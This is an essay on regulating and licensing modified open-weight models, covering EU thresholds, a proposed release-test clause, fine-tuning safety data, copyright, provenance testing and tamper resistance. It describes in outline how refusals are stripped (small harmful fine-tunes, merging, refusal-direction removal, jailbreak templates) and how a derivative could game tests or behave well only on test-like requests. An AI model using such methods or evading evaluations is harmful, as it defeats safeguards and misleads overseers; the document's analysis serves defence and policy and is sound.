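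For general-purpose AI models, which include most large open-weight models, the EU uses a computing threshold instead of a plan. In its guidelines, the European Commission (2025) presumes that somebody who modifies a model becomes the provider of a new one if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. The Commission expects this to be rare. Even then, the modifier's duties cover only the modification, such as documenting the changes and the new training data. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's summary, adds that the threshold never applies to the original provider, whose later training always counts as part of the same model.

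The guidelines on general-purpose models are not binding, but the Commission has been able to fine providers since 2 August 2026. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* reports that officials expect to continue relying mainly on technical discussions with companies. The high-risk rules don't apply yet, because an amendment, Regulation 2026/1744, postponed them to late 2027 or 2028. In June the Commission was still preparing its guidelines on substantial modification.

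### Cheap changes with large effects

A threshold based on computing power misses almost every modification discussed so far. Suppose the company trained its chat model on 15 trillion tokens. Processing a token takes roughly as much computing power in fine-tuning as in the original training, so a modifier would reach the threshold after about 5 trillion tokens. A thousand examples of 500 tokens each, used three times, come to 1.5 million tokens, less than a three-millionth of that. Yet the worst 1,000 examples from Dolly removed most of a Llama model's refusals. Merging models and removing a refusal direction take even less computing power.

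Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) points out that a modifier that stays below the threshold isn't a provider and has no duty to tell the original provider what it did. Perhaps nobody then updates the model's documentation. Orrick reads the guidelines as implying that the original provider usually remains responsible. It therefore advises providers to restrict by contract the kinds of fine-tuning licensees may do, and to require them to report modifications. It's also unclear whether a series of small modifications is added together when applying the threshold.

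Open-weight developers who follow this advice would probably lose an exemption under the AI Act. The Act exempts free and open-source models from some documentation duties, but only if the licence lets people modify the model freely. The Commission tolerates safety terms that restrict dangerous uses, but a closed list restricts modification itself. This wouldn't affect the most powerful models, which the Act classes as posing systemic risk, because they don't qualify for the exemption.

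Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, propose keeping a compute threshold but adding "consequence scanning", a review of whether the modification introduces or amplifies a risk. One of their examples is a model that falsely accuses a law professor of a crime because somebody fine-tuned it on news reports of similar accusations at the same organisation. That fine-tune might cost a few dollars, so a compute threshold would miss it, but a review of its consequences could catch the problem.

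They also want the provider to test the original model on standard benchmarks, and the modifier to test its own version in the setting where people will use it. If the modified model gives harmful advice and the original doesn't, the modification is probably the cause.

A third option is to measure how much the model's behaviour has changed. *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025) examined this for the Commission's Joint Research Centre. One approach compares the original and modified models' abilities or their answers to the same questions, and the other uses proxies such as computing power and the amount of data. Reports in the same series informed the guidelines, which settled on a proxy. This is understandable because a regulator has to sort thousands of models cheaply. Direct measurement is more realistic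 for a licence, which covers the derivatives of one release.

### One manufacturer and one use

The FDA's method works partly because the same firm makes the device, writes the plan and carries out the changes. The firm has the original training data, keeps the test data secret and answers to a regulator that can take action against it. With an open-weight model, the company writes the list, but people it has never met make the changes. The company can't write an impact assessment that covers everything they might do, because it doesn't know which changes they will combine.

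The intended use is also much narrower. A specialist can usually tell whether software that looks for lesions is right about an image. A chat model answers questions on any subject, and "safe" means something different for a hospital, a children's tutor and a security researcher. The Congressional Research Service counted about 1,450 AI-enabled devices on the US market in June 2026, apparently none of them based on generative AI. The FDA's plans therefore have no track record with the kind of model the company is releasing.

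In a related point about Europe, CERRE says that identifying a substantial modification depends on comparing a system with an assessed baseline, which a general-purpose system usually lacks. The company can fill this gap for its own release by publishing the original model's test results with the weights. Licensees would then have results to compare with their own, even if those results cover only part of what matters.

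### A test condition for the licence

The company could add a condition like this to the draft clause:

> **Release Test**
>
> (a) Except for testing, You may use or share a Derivative only if it is on the list and has passed the Release Test.
>
> (b) The licensor publishes the Release Test as a numbered version, which fixes the type and number of requests, the settings for generating answers, the program that judges the answers, and the pass marks.
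>
> (c) You must test the Derivative in the form people will use, after the last change to its weights.
>
> (d) The Derivative passes if its harmful-response rate is at most 3 percentage points above that of the Model as first released, and it meets the pass marks for coherent answers and for answering harmless requests.
>
> (e) If the Derivative fails, You must record the result. You may change the Derivative and test it again on requests You have not used before.

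NVIDIA's old guardrail clause also restricted an effect, but it named no test and no limit. With both specified, the hospital can find out whether it has complied. In the invented example, the rate starts at 2%, so the limit is 5%. Quantisation alone (4%) and fine-tuning alone (5%) both pass, but the combination (15%) fails, and nobody had to predict the interaction to detect it.

The condition also means the company no longer has to test every possible combination. Licensees will build only a small fraction of them, and each licensee tests its own. Order, repetition and the content of private data no longer need separate features, because the finished model already reflects them.

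Paragraph (d) requires every derivative to be compared with the first release because small increases could otherwise add up. If each modifier compared its model only with the one it had downloaded, five modifiers in a row could each add 3 percentage points and raise the rate from 2% to 17%.

With the added test, the hospital can no longer learn before training whether the result will be lawful, as it could under the original draft. A solver can only rule out plans that are certain to fail, so the hospital might spend months on an adapter that then fails the test. The company could reduce this risk by testing some complete recipes itself and exempting licensees who follow them exactly from the test.

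The list is still useful alongside a good test, because a test made of ordinary requests won't find a backdoor or reveal that the training data came from a badly behaved derivative. The list can forbid merging with unknown models and training on other derivatives' outputs, two ways such problems could enter a model. The test should also include known jailbreak templates, because a model that refuses plain harmful requests may still answer them when they are placed inside a template.

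### How many requests a test needs

The more requests a test includes, the less often a model that exceeds the limit passes by luck. If the limit is 5% and a derivative's true harmful-response rate is 7%, a test of 240 randomly chosen requests would produce about 17 harmful answers on average. The derivative would pass if it gave 12 or fewer, which would happen about one time in seven. On a test of 1,840 requests, it would pass less than one time in a thousand.

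Retesting makes a small test much weaker. If the licensee retrained the model ten times without improving it and tested each version on 240 new requests, there would be about a 77% chance that at least one would pass. The FDA's rule about recording failures helps because the record would show any failures as well as the pass. The company could also require a larger test after the first failure.

### Why a safety score needs a capability score

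The strongest evidence on how reliable such a test is comes from Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, a study for the Canadian AI Safety Institute. They trained LoRA adapters for four chat models on five harmless datasets, with four settings for each combination of model and dataset. After each of five passes through the data, they tested the models on 1,840 harmful questions from several benchmarks. For four of the datasets, they could also check whether the model had learned its task.

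The table gives the share of answers that Llama Guard 3 judged unsafe, for the adapter that was best at its task. "Failure" means failing the invented 3-point limit.

| Training data | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (released model) | 9.39% | 5.11% | 27.01% | 6.80% |
| GSM8k (school maths) | 11.23% | 6.93% | 8.46% | 7.03% |
| Science10k (science with reasoning) | 10.76% | 3.62% | 14.15% | 5.71% |
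| ARC (multiple-choice science) | 10.65% | 6.51% | 48.74%, fails | 35.76%, fails |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 17.14%, fails | 7.78% | 5.18% | 7.10% |

Thirteen of the sixteen models would pass, and two of the three failures are probably false alarms. The ARC dataset teaches a model to answer with a single letter, and some Qwen models trained on it answered harmful questions the same way. Llama Guard labelled many of these answers unsafe, although an answer of "C" gives no help with a crime. The models had lost the ability to hold a conversation, and the labels made this look like a loss of safety.

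Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend always reporting a measure of coherence with the safety score. They use perplexity, which is high when another language model assigns the text a low probability. Under the licence, a model with incoherent answers could be given a different test instead of failing outright. It would still need a safety test. Vishnubhotla and colleagues cite work showing that harmful requests rewritten as multiple-choice questions can get past a model's refusals, and a model that answers only in letters might fail to refuse them.

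The opposite error is to reward a model for being useless. One way to improve a score is SafeLoRA, which adjusts an adapter after training to preserve the original safety behaviour. Vishnubhotla and colleagues applied it to Llama-3.1-8B on school maths:

| Version | Correct answers | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Released model | 45.94% | 5.11% |
| Ordinary adapter | 68.46% | 6.93% |
| SafeLoRA, version with the lowest harm score | 49.73% | 2.50% |
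| SafeLoRA, version with the best accuracy | 67.78% | 3.18% |

Someone who looked only at safety would choose the version at 2.50% and give up most of what the model had learned. The version at 3.18% keeps almost all of it. The licence's pass mark for harmless requests helps prevent a similar mistake, because without it a model that refused everything would get a perfect score.

Whether a model passes can depend on the benchmark. By the end of its maths training, Llama-3.1-8B's harmful-response rate was well below its original level on SORRY-Bench but above it on BeaverTails-Intent. The result can also depend on the judge. One judge checked for harmful content and the other for any compliance with the request, and their results for Llama-3.2-1B often moved in opposite directions as training continued. The licence must therefore name the benchmark and the judge, and the company's choice will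 permit some derivatives that another reasonable choice would have forbidden.

The timing of the test also matters, because the harmful-response rate generally rose in the first one or two passes through the data and fell again later. An early test would have given the wrong result for many of the final models, so paragraph (c) requires a test of the finished model. All of this evidence comes from models with at most 8 billion weights, fine-tuned with LoRA adapters and tested with English questions.

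### Who should run the test?

The simplest arrangement is for licensees to run the test themselves. Under the FDA's system, manufacturers also run their own tests and keep the records. Their results are credible because manufacturers face legal consequences for false records, whereas a hobbyist who uploads a merged model under a pseudonym does not.

If the company published the requests in full, a licensee could train the model to refuse exactly those. Keeping the requests secret would prevent this, but somebody other than the licensee would then have to run the test. The company could do it, though a hospital might not want to hand over a model trained on patients' notes. The hospital could instead keep the weights and let the company send requests to the hospital's server, but the server would then hold a copy of the requests, so the company would need new ones for the next attempt. A dishonest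 licensee could also connect the server to the original model, which would pass easily.

A mixed system seems best. Licensees would test internal derivatives themselves, on a published sample of requests, and keep the results. For public derivatives, an independent tester would check the uploaded weights using secret requests. The draft clause already distinguishes internal from public use, and a public model can affect many more people. Anyone can also download a public model and repeat the published part of the test.

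The licence can forbid some ways of gaming the test in a single sentence. A licensee could add a repair adapter for the test and remove it afterwards, or quantise the model after it has passed. Paragraph (c) forbids both. It doesn't stop somebody from building a model that behaves well only on requests that resemble a test, and no fixed set of requests can rule out such a model.

### What it costs a small developer

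Small models need little computing power. Vishnubhotla and colleagues ran all their fine-tuning on a single rented graphics card. If each answer to the 1,840 questions is about 300 tokens long, the whole test produces about 550,000 tokens. A card that generates a total of 1,000 tokens a second across simultaneous requests would take about nine minutes, while a hobbyist's laptop at 20 tokens a second would take nearly eight hours. The judge then has to read all the answers.

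Quantisation without training is the easiest modification to exempt from individual testing. The same program, run on the same release with the same settings, produces practically the same model for everyone, so the company can test it once and publish the fingerprint of the result. Hacker and Holweg similarly propose simpler compliance options for small firms, while keeping them liable for the harm their models cause.

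Expertise is likely to cost more than computing. The hospital has to check that its note-taker describes overdoses accurately without helping anyone cause one, and no general benchmark tests for that. The volunteers' task is even harder, because a standard English test would show little about how their model behaves in a language with few speakers. Vishnubhotla and colleagues warn that the effects of fine-tuning may differ between languages. Somebody would have to translate the requests and find a judge that can read the answers. If the company left that to the volunteers, the test could cost them far more than the adapter did.

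## Could a developer detect and stop a derivative outside the list?

A developer probably could not detect and stop a derivative outside the list if the person who made it wanted to hide it. The developer can often show that a model descends from its release, but can seldom show how somebody modified the model or what data they used. US law may also give the developer no right to object. A licence has more influence on companies that want to obey the law, and on the websites and cloud services that handle their models.

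The hobbyist merged the company's model with one that does not refuse requests and uploaded the result. The licence helps the company only if it binds the hobbyist, the company can find the merged model and prove a breach, and the remedy comes early enough to prevent harm.

### Does copyright cover weights?

Software licences mostly work through copyright, because copying a program without permission is infringement and the licence grants that permission. Henderson and Lemley (2024) argue in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* that this probably doesn't work for weights in the United States. US copyright protects what human authors create. Engineers choose the data and the training method, but an automated process sets the billions of numbers. The law also excludes procedures and methods of operation, and weights look a lot like a procedure for turning inputs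 into outputs.

Henderson and Lemley distinguish weights from compiled software, which copyright covers even though it is also a string of numbers that nobody wrote by hand. They argue that a compiler translates code a programmer wrote, whereas weights have no human-written original. They also don't think the developer can rely on the training data, since developers rarely own that data and collecting whatever is available online isn't a creative selection. Copyright probably covers the software that runs the model, but users can easily run the weights with other software.

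A developer could try training its model to memorise a text it owns, then argue that anyone who copies the weights copies the text. Henderson and Lemley doubt that developers would argue this in court, because rights holders use the same argument against them. The argument has since worked for rights holders in Germany. On 31 July 2026 a Munich court held that a model that has memorised protected songs contains infringing copies of them, according to Reed Smith's *GEMA notches a second transatlantic AI copyright win in Germany*.

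Other legal systems may protect weights differently. The EU has a separate right for databases, which rewards investment instead of authorship, and *Training Foundation Models as Data Compression* (2024) argues that it could cover weights, including those of a fine-tuned model. In China, Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, had trained a model that turns selfies into animated characters, and a rival's app used a model with almost the same architecture and parameters. On 31 March 2025, the Beijing Intellectual Property Court ruled for Douyin under unfair-competition law but not under copyright law, according to National Law Review's *Artificial Intelligence Models Can Be Protected with the Anti-Unfair Competition Law* (2025).

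No court appears to have ruled on an open-weight licence in 2025 or 2026. The Beijing case is the closest, but it isn't very similar, because Douyin hadn't offered its model to the public and the defendant was a commercial competitor. A court might rule differently if the developer had published the weights and a volunteer had broken one term of the licence.

### Why a condition is stronger than a promise

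If copyright does cover the weights, the wording of the licence matters a great deal. The leading US case is *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008). According to Judge Hochberg's opinion, Jacobsen managed an open-source project that produced software for programming the chips in model trains. He accused Katzer's company of copying some of the files into a commercial product without the authors' names, the copyright notices or the description of changes that the licence required.

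The trial court treated these requirements as contractual promises. It would not presume that a breach of contract causes irreparable harm, so it refused a preliminary injunction. The appeal court disagreed, because the licence let people copy, modify and distribute the software "provided that" they met its terms, and those words normally create a condition. Anyone who fails to meet a condition is acting without permission and infringes the copyright. The appeal court sent the case back for the trial court to reconsider the injunction.

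The difference mattered because the software was free. Both sides admitted that damages for breach of contract might be impossible to calculate, so an order to stop was the only useful remedy. The same would probably be true of a free model.

The opinion also supports the basic idea of a closed list, because it states that a copyright holder may permit some modifications and prevent others. Jacobsen's licence contained an or-group, in feature-model terms. Anyone who changed the software had to do at least one of four things: make the changes freely available, keep the modified version inside their own organisation, rename the changed programs and document the differences, or make another arrangement with the copyright holder. The invented company should therefore put its list in the sentence that grants the rights, after "provided that", rather than among the licensee's duties further down.

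But nobody in that case disputed that Jacobsen owned a copyright. If weights aren't protected by copyright, turning a promise into a condition doesn't help the company.

### What a contract can do instead

A contract can exist without copyright, but it needs agreement. According to Henderson and Lemley, most US courts hold users to a website's terms if a conspicuous link gave reasonable notice. The official download pages for Llama and Stable Diffusion go further and require users to click to accept the terms. Chae and colleagues say that users often don't get reasonable notice of a use policy because the model card doesn't mention it.

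Agreement may not be enough, because federal copyright law overrides state-law claims that try to do the same job. This is called pre-emption, and US courts disagree about how far it goes. Henderson and Lemley contrast three cases:

- In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), an appeal court held that a simple two-party contract isn't equivalent to a copyright and is therefore enforceable. Many courts follow this.
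- In 2022 another appeal court ruled against Genius, a website for song lyrics, which had accused Google of breaking its terms by copying its transcriptions. Genius didn't own the lyrics, and its contract claim amounted to control over copying.
- In 2024 a California judge rejected claims by X, formerly Twitter, against a company that had scraped and sold public posts. He thought X was trying to set up a private copyright system of its own.

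These disagreements are a particular problem for a closed list of permitted modifications, because it restricts the making of derivatives. Henderson and Lemley expect courts that favour pre-emption to be hostile to terms that restrict copying or making derivatives, because copyright law governs those acts. They expect terms against harmful uses to have the best chance of being enforced, since a ban on impersonating people, for example, protects something other than control over copies. The company could argue that the list's purpose is public safety, but an ordinary acceptable use policy may well be easier to enforce.

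A contract also binds only the people who agreed to it. Suppose somebody accepts the terms on the company's download page, then uploads a copy elsewhere without including them. The hobbyist downloads that copy and never sees the licence. If copyright protects the weights, the hobbyist still needs the company's permission and has only the rights the licence grants. If it doesn't, the company may have a claim against the uploader but probably has none against the hobbyist. Henderson and Lemley note that people regularly re-upload models with the licence terms changed or missing.

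### Testing whether one model descends from another

A company can't enforce even a binding licence if it can't recognise derivatives of its model. Researchers have developed provenance tests that compare two models and estimate whether one descends from the other or both descend from a common ancestor.

Some tests compare the models' behaviour. *Stemma* (2026) builds a fingerprint from the probabilities that the original model assigns to possible next tokens, then sends text to the suspect model and examines its replies. It doesn't need the suspect model's weights, so it can test a model offered only as an online service. It is designed to recognise a related model after ordinary modifications.

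*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) uses the order of a developer's training data to test whether a suspect model derives from the developer's own. Developers normally shuffle their training examples at random, and the last examples used in training leave the strongest traces. An independently trained model can't reflect that random order. So if the suspect model tends to assign higher probability to the developer's late examples than to its early ones, the developer can calculate how often chance alone would produce so strong a pattern. If that would happen only one time in a million, the suspect almost certainly descends from the developer's model. The developer doesn't have to plant anything in the model beforehand, but it does need a record of the order.

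*Witness Overlap* (2026) gives recent error rates for a test that uses only a model's outputs. It covered 176 language models.

| Pairs of models | Test found a relationship | Test found none |
|---|---|---|
| 160 related pairs | 146 | 14 |
| 2,400 unrelated pairs | 1 | 2,399 |

The test missed about 9% of the related pairs and raised only one false alarm. That is accurate enough for checking a particular suspected model, but less so for searching a whole website. Suppose a site hosts a million models, 1,000 of which descend from the company's release. At these rates, the test would find about 910 of them and wrongly flag about 420 others, so almost one in three flagged models would be a false alarm. One false alarm is too few to measure the rate precisely, so the true rate could be much higher or lower. The company would need a second, independent test before it accused anybody.

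Evidence that two models are related also doesn't show which came first. *Witness Overlap* has a second stage that uses other models in the same family to infer the order. Merged models are harder to trace because they have several parents, and many earlier tests pick only the most likely one. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) instead returns a set of relatives, with a limit on the error rate. When two of 50 candidates were true relatives, the set included both 96% of the time and contained 2.1 models on average.

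*Stemma* assumes that nobody has adapted the suspect model or its interface to evade the test. That assumption is reasonable if a company forgot to credit its source, but not if somebody is deliberately breaking the licence.

### Why descent doesn't prove a breach

Under a closed list, proof that a model descends from the release is not enough to establish a breach, as it would be if the licence forbade all derivatives, because the permitted derivatives descend from the release too. Even a perfect provenance test would give the same result for the hospital's lawful note-taker and the hobbyist's merged model, so the company also has to know each model's configuration.

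If the weights are public, it can work out some of this:

| Choice in the invented licence | What the company could learn from public weights |
|---|---|
| Distribution | The model is public, since anyone can download it |
| Merging | Possibly the other parent, if the company tests the right candidate |
| Method | Sometimes, from the shape of the change |
| Training data | Very little |

The company can look for signs of an adapter by subtracting its own weights from the derivative's. If the difference is exactly the product of two thin tables, each 8 numbers wide, somebody probably added an adapter of that size. Full fine-tuning would almost never leave such a simple difference. But quantising the model afterwards adds rounding errors that make the pattern harder to detect, and removing a refusal direction leaves the same kind of difference as a very small adapter.

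The training data is the most important choice and the hardest to recover. The safest and the most harmful of the adapters trained on Dolly had the same shape and settings. The company could not readily tell from the weights whether either licensee had used listed data. The test based on training order doesn't help, because it needs the order of the licensee's training examples, which only the licensee has. If the model runs on a private server, the company can't inspect the weights at all.

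A condition on test results is easier to check than a list of permitted modifications, at least for public models. The most practical way to enforce the list is probably to enforce the draft licence's requirement that every public derivative carry a record of its history. If a provenance test shows that a model descends from the release and the model has no record, the company has found a breach without having to reconstruct how the model was modified. A licensee could still publish a false record, but that takes more effort and leaves evidence of intent.

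### How licences disappear along the chain

At present the company would find records missing for most models. *Don't Trust the Label* (2026) cites a finding that only 7.1% of the models on Hugging Face declare their training datasets in the site's metadata. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) found licence information for 128,157 models and none for the other 188,976, about 60% of the total.

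When a derivative does have a licence, that licence often differs from its parent's. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), which examined about two million models on Hugging Face, found that licences tend to become more permissive from parent to derivative. Some derivatives of models under a non-commercial Creative Commons licence carry the MIT licence, which allows nearly everything.

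*From Hugging Face to GitHub* (2025) traced licences from datasets to models, and from models to the software projects that use them. The table shows how often the type of licence stayed the same at each step.

| Type of licence | Dataset to model | Model to software project |
|---|---|---|
| Permissive | 82.8% | 91.9% |
| Non-commercial | 20.7% | 6.7% |
| Share-alike | 3.9% | 1.7% |
| Written for machine learning | Not given | 0.4% |

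The last row is the most relevant to a closed list, because a closed list would be a licence of that type. A lost label isn't always a breach, since whether a share-alike licence on data extends to a model trained on it depends on the facts, according to the law firm Cooley's *Unlocking the Weights*. But people also ignore duties that are clear and easy. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) found that where a model came with a complete licence and copyright notice, only 121 of 2,104 links from models to applications (5.75%) preserved the notice. If so few developers copy a line of text, the company can't expect many to keep fingerprints of their training files voluntarily.

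*New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use Clauses* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2025) describes the tools for detecting breaches as "severely lacking". Existing scanners can find licensed code in a project but can't detect what people use it for. Writing a restriction has become much easier than finding out whether anyone obeys it. McDuff and colleagues run a website that generates licences with use restrictions, and users created over 300 in 14 months. To detect breaches, they suggest combining provenance tests and watermarks in outputs with a public forum where people can report violations.

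### How people found Kimi inside Cursor

A case from March 2026 shows how derivatives tend to be discovered. Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, launched a model called Composer 2 without saying that it was based on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. According to VentureBeat's *Cursor's Composer 2 was secretly built on a Chinese AI model*, a developer intercepted the tool's network traffic within hours and found a model name that included "kimi-k2p5-rl". Cursor confirmed the connection, and a co-founder said that not mentioning it had been a mistake.

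The discovery depended on an oversight rather than a provenance test. Cursor had blocked this kind of interception with its previous model, and it soon did so again. The developer took "RL" in the leaked name, which stands for reinforcement learning, to mean that Composer 2 was just Kimi with reinforcement learning added. People learned from the companies' statements that Cursor had also continued Kimi's pretraining, and Cursor said that its own training accounted for about three quarters of the total computing power. Under a closed list that permitted reinforcement learning but not further pretraining, the leaked name would have wrongly suggested that Composer 2 was permitted.

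It wasn't a proven breach either. VentureBeat suggests that Cursor may not have met the licence's attribution requirement at first. But Willison (2026) reproduces a statement in which Moonshot congratulates Cursor and says that Cursor used Kimi through Fireworks AI, a hosting company, under an authorised commercial partnership. An outsider who correctly identified the parent model could not have known about that agreement. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that Cursor's next model, Composer 2.5, also started from Kimi K2.5.

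### Malicious users and everyone else

One objection is that somebody who wants a model for crime won't read the licence, and the record so far supports this. Stable Diffusion's terms forbid harassment, yet people have widely used modified versions to make sexual images of real people without their consent. As of late 2024, Henderson and Lemley knew of no developer that had gone to court over such terms. The San Francisco City Attorney instead brought a lawsuit against websites that offered such images.

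Developers may be reluctant to sue because many of them trained on data scraped from websites whose terms forbid it, and a ruling that strengthened such terms could hurt them. Winning might not achieve much either. Meta sent takedown requests to sites hosting unofficial copies of its first Llama model in 2023, but gave up as the copies spread and people contested the requests.

A list could still have an effect without reliable detection, because most derivatives don't come from criminals. A hospital, a bank or a software company has lawyers and something to lose. Cooley tells its clients that the licence is "the threshold issue" when they consider an open-weight model, and advises them to check the provenance and licensing history of any weights someone else has modified. A company that follows this advice would avoid a derivative with no record, even if nobody could have proved a breach.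 That matters for safety because harmless fine-tuning can accidentally weaken refusals, even when a careful company does it.

Hosting sites can influence many people at once. *Don't Trust the Label* recommends that Hugging Face and GitHub automatically display the licences of everything a model was made from. It also advises rights holders who need compliance to use contracts or gated access, which requires people to accept terms before downloading. A host could also refuse uploads that lack a record, as a condition of using the site. That rule would work even if copyright doesn't protect weights, because it would rest on the host's agreement with the uploader. People could still share files elsewhere, where fewer users would find them.

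Cloud services could supply the evidence that provenance tests can't. Cursor used Kimi on a Fireworks platform that hosts both reinforcement learning and the finished model. A service that runs the training can record the starting weights, method, data files and order of steps, so it could check a job against the developer's list before starting it. The developer could require this in its contract with the service. But open weights appeal to organisations because they can keep sensitive data on their own machines. The hospital would probably train on its own computers, so the developer would have to trust the hospital's records.

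Governments can also give a licence term more force. Henderson and Lemley would rather have legislators decide which uses of AI to forbid than leave it to companies, whose terms can also obstruct research and competition. They describe a California law that combines legislation with licence terms. It requires AI developers to label generated content with marks that software can detect, and to require licensees to keep the system able to do this. A developer that learns a licensee has removed this ability must revoke the licence within 96 hours. This effectively bans one modification, and a closed list would need similar legal support to have much effect on people who never agreed to it.

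### Weights that resist harmful training

A technical alternative is to make the weights harder to misuse. Ordinary safety training teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, and tamper-resistant training aims to keep it refusing even after somebody tries to train the refusals out. Researchers typically simulate such attempts during training and adjust the weights so that the attempts fail or take much longer. The model should still learn harmless tasks normally, because otherwise there would be little reason to release its weights.

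Weights that resisted harmful modification would avoid most of the problems in this section. Such resistance doesn't depend on copyright, agreement or detection, and it works on computers the developer doesn't control, but it isn't dependable yet. Henderson and Lemley wrote in 2024 that no method reliably prevented harmful modification of released weights, and cited work showing that somebody with unlimited resources can always break the safeguards. The realistic aim is therefore to make harmful modification harder. The fine-tuning experiments of 2026 suggest that popular open-weight models have little of this resistance.

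Making safeguards more expensive to remove is still worthwhile. Henderson and Lemley cite an experiment in which less than a dollar's worth of fine-tuning removed the safeguards from a version of ChatGPT. A defence that made this a thousand times as expensive would raise the price to as much as $1,000, which would deter many casual users but not a well-funded group. However, once one person has paid and uploaded the result, everyone else can download it for free unless the hosting sites take it down.

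Tamper resistance also can't enforce the company's list as written. It would act on what the model learns in training, whereas the list describes methods, data sources and distribution. It might stop a permitted adapter whose data happened to weaken refusals, and do nothing about a harmless merge that the list forbids. It could also interfere with the hospital's training, because notes about overdoses may resemble the data it is meant to resist.
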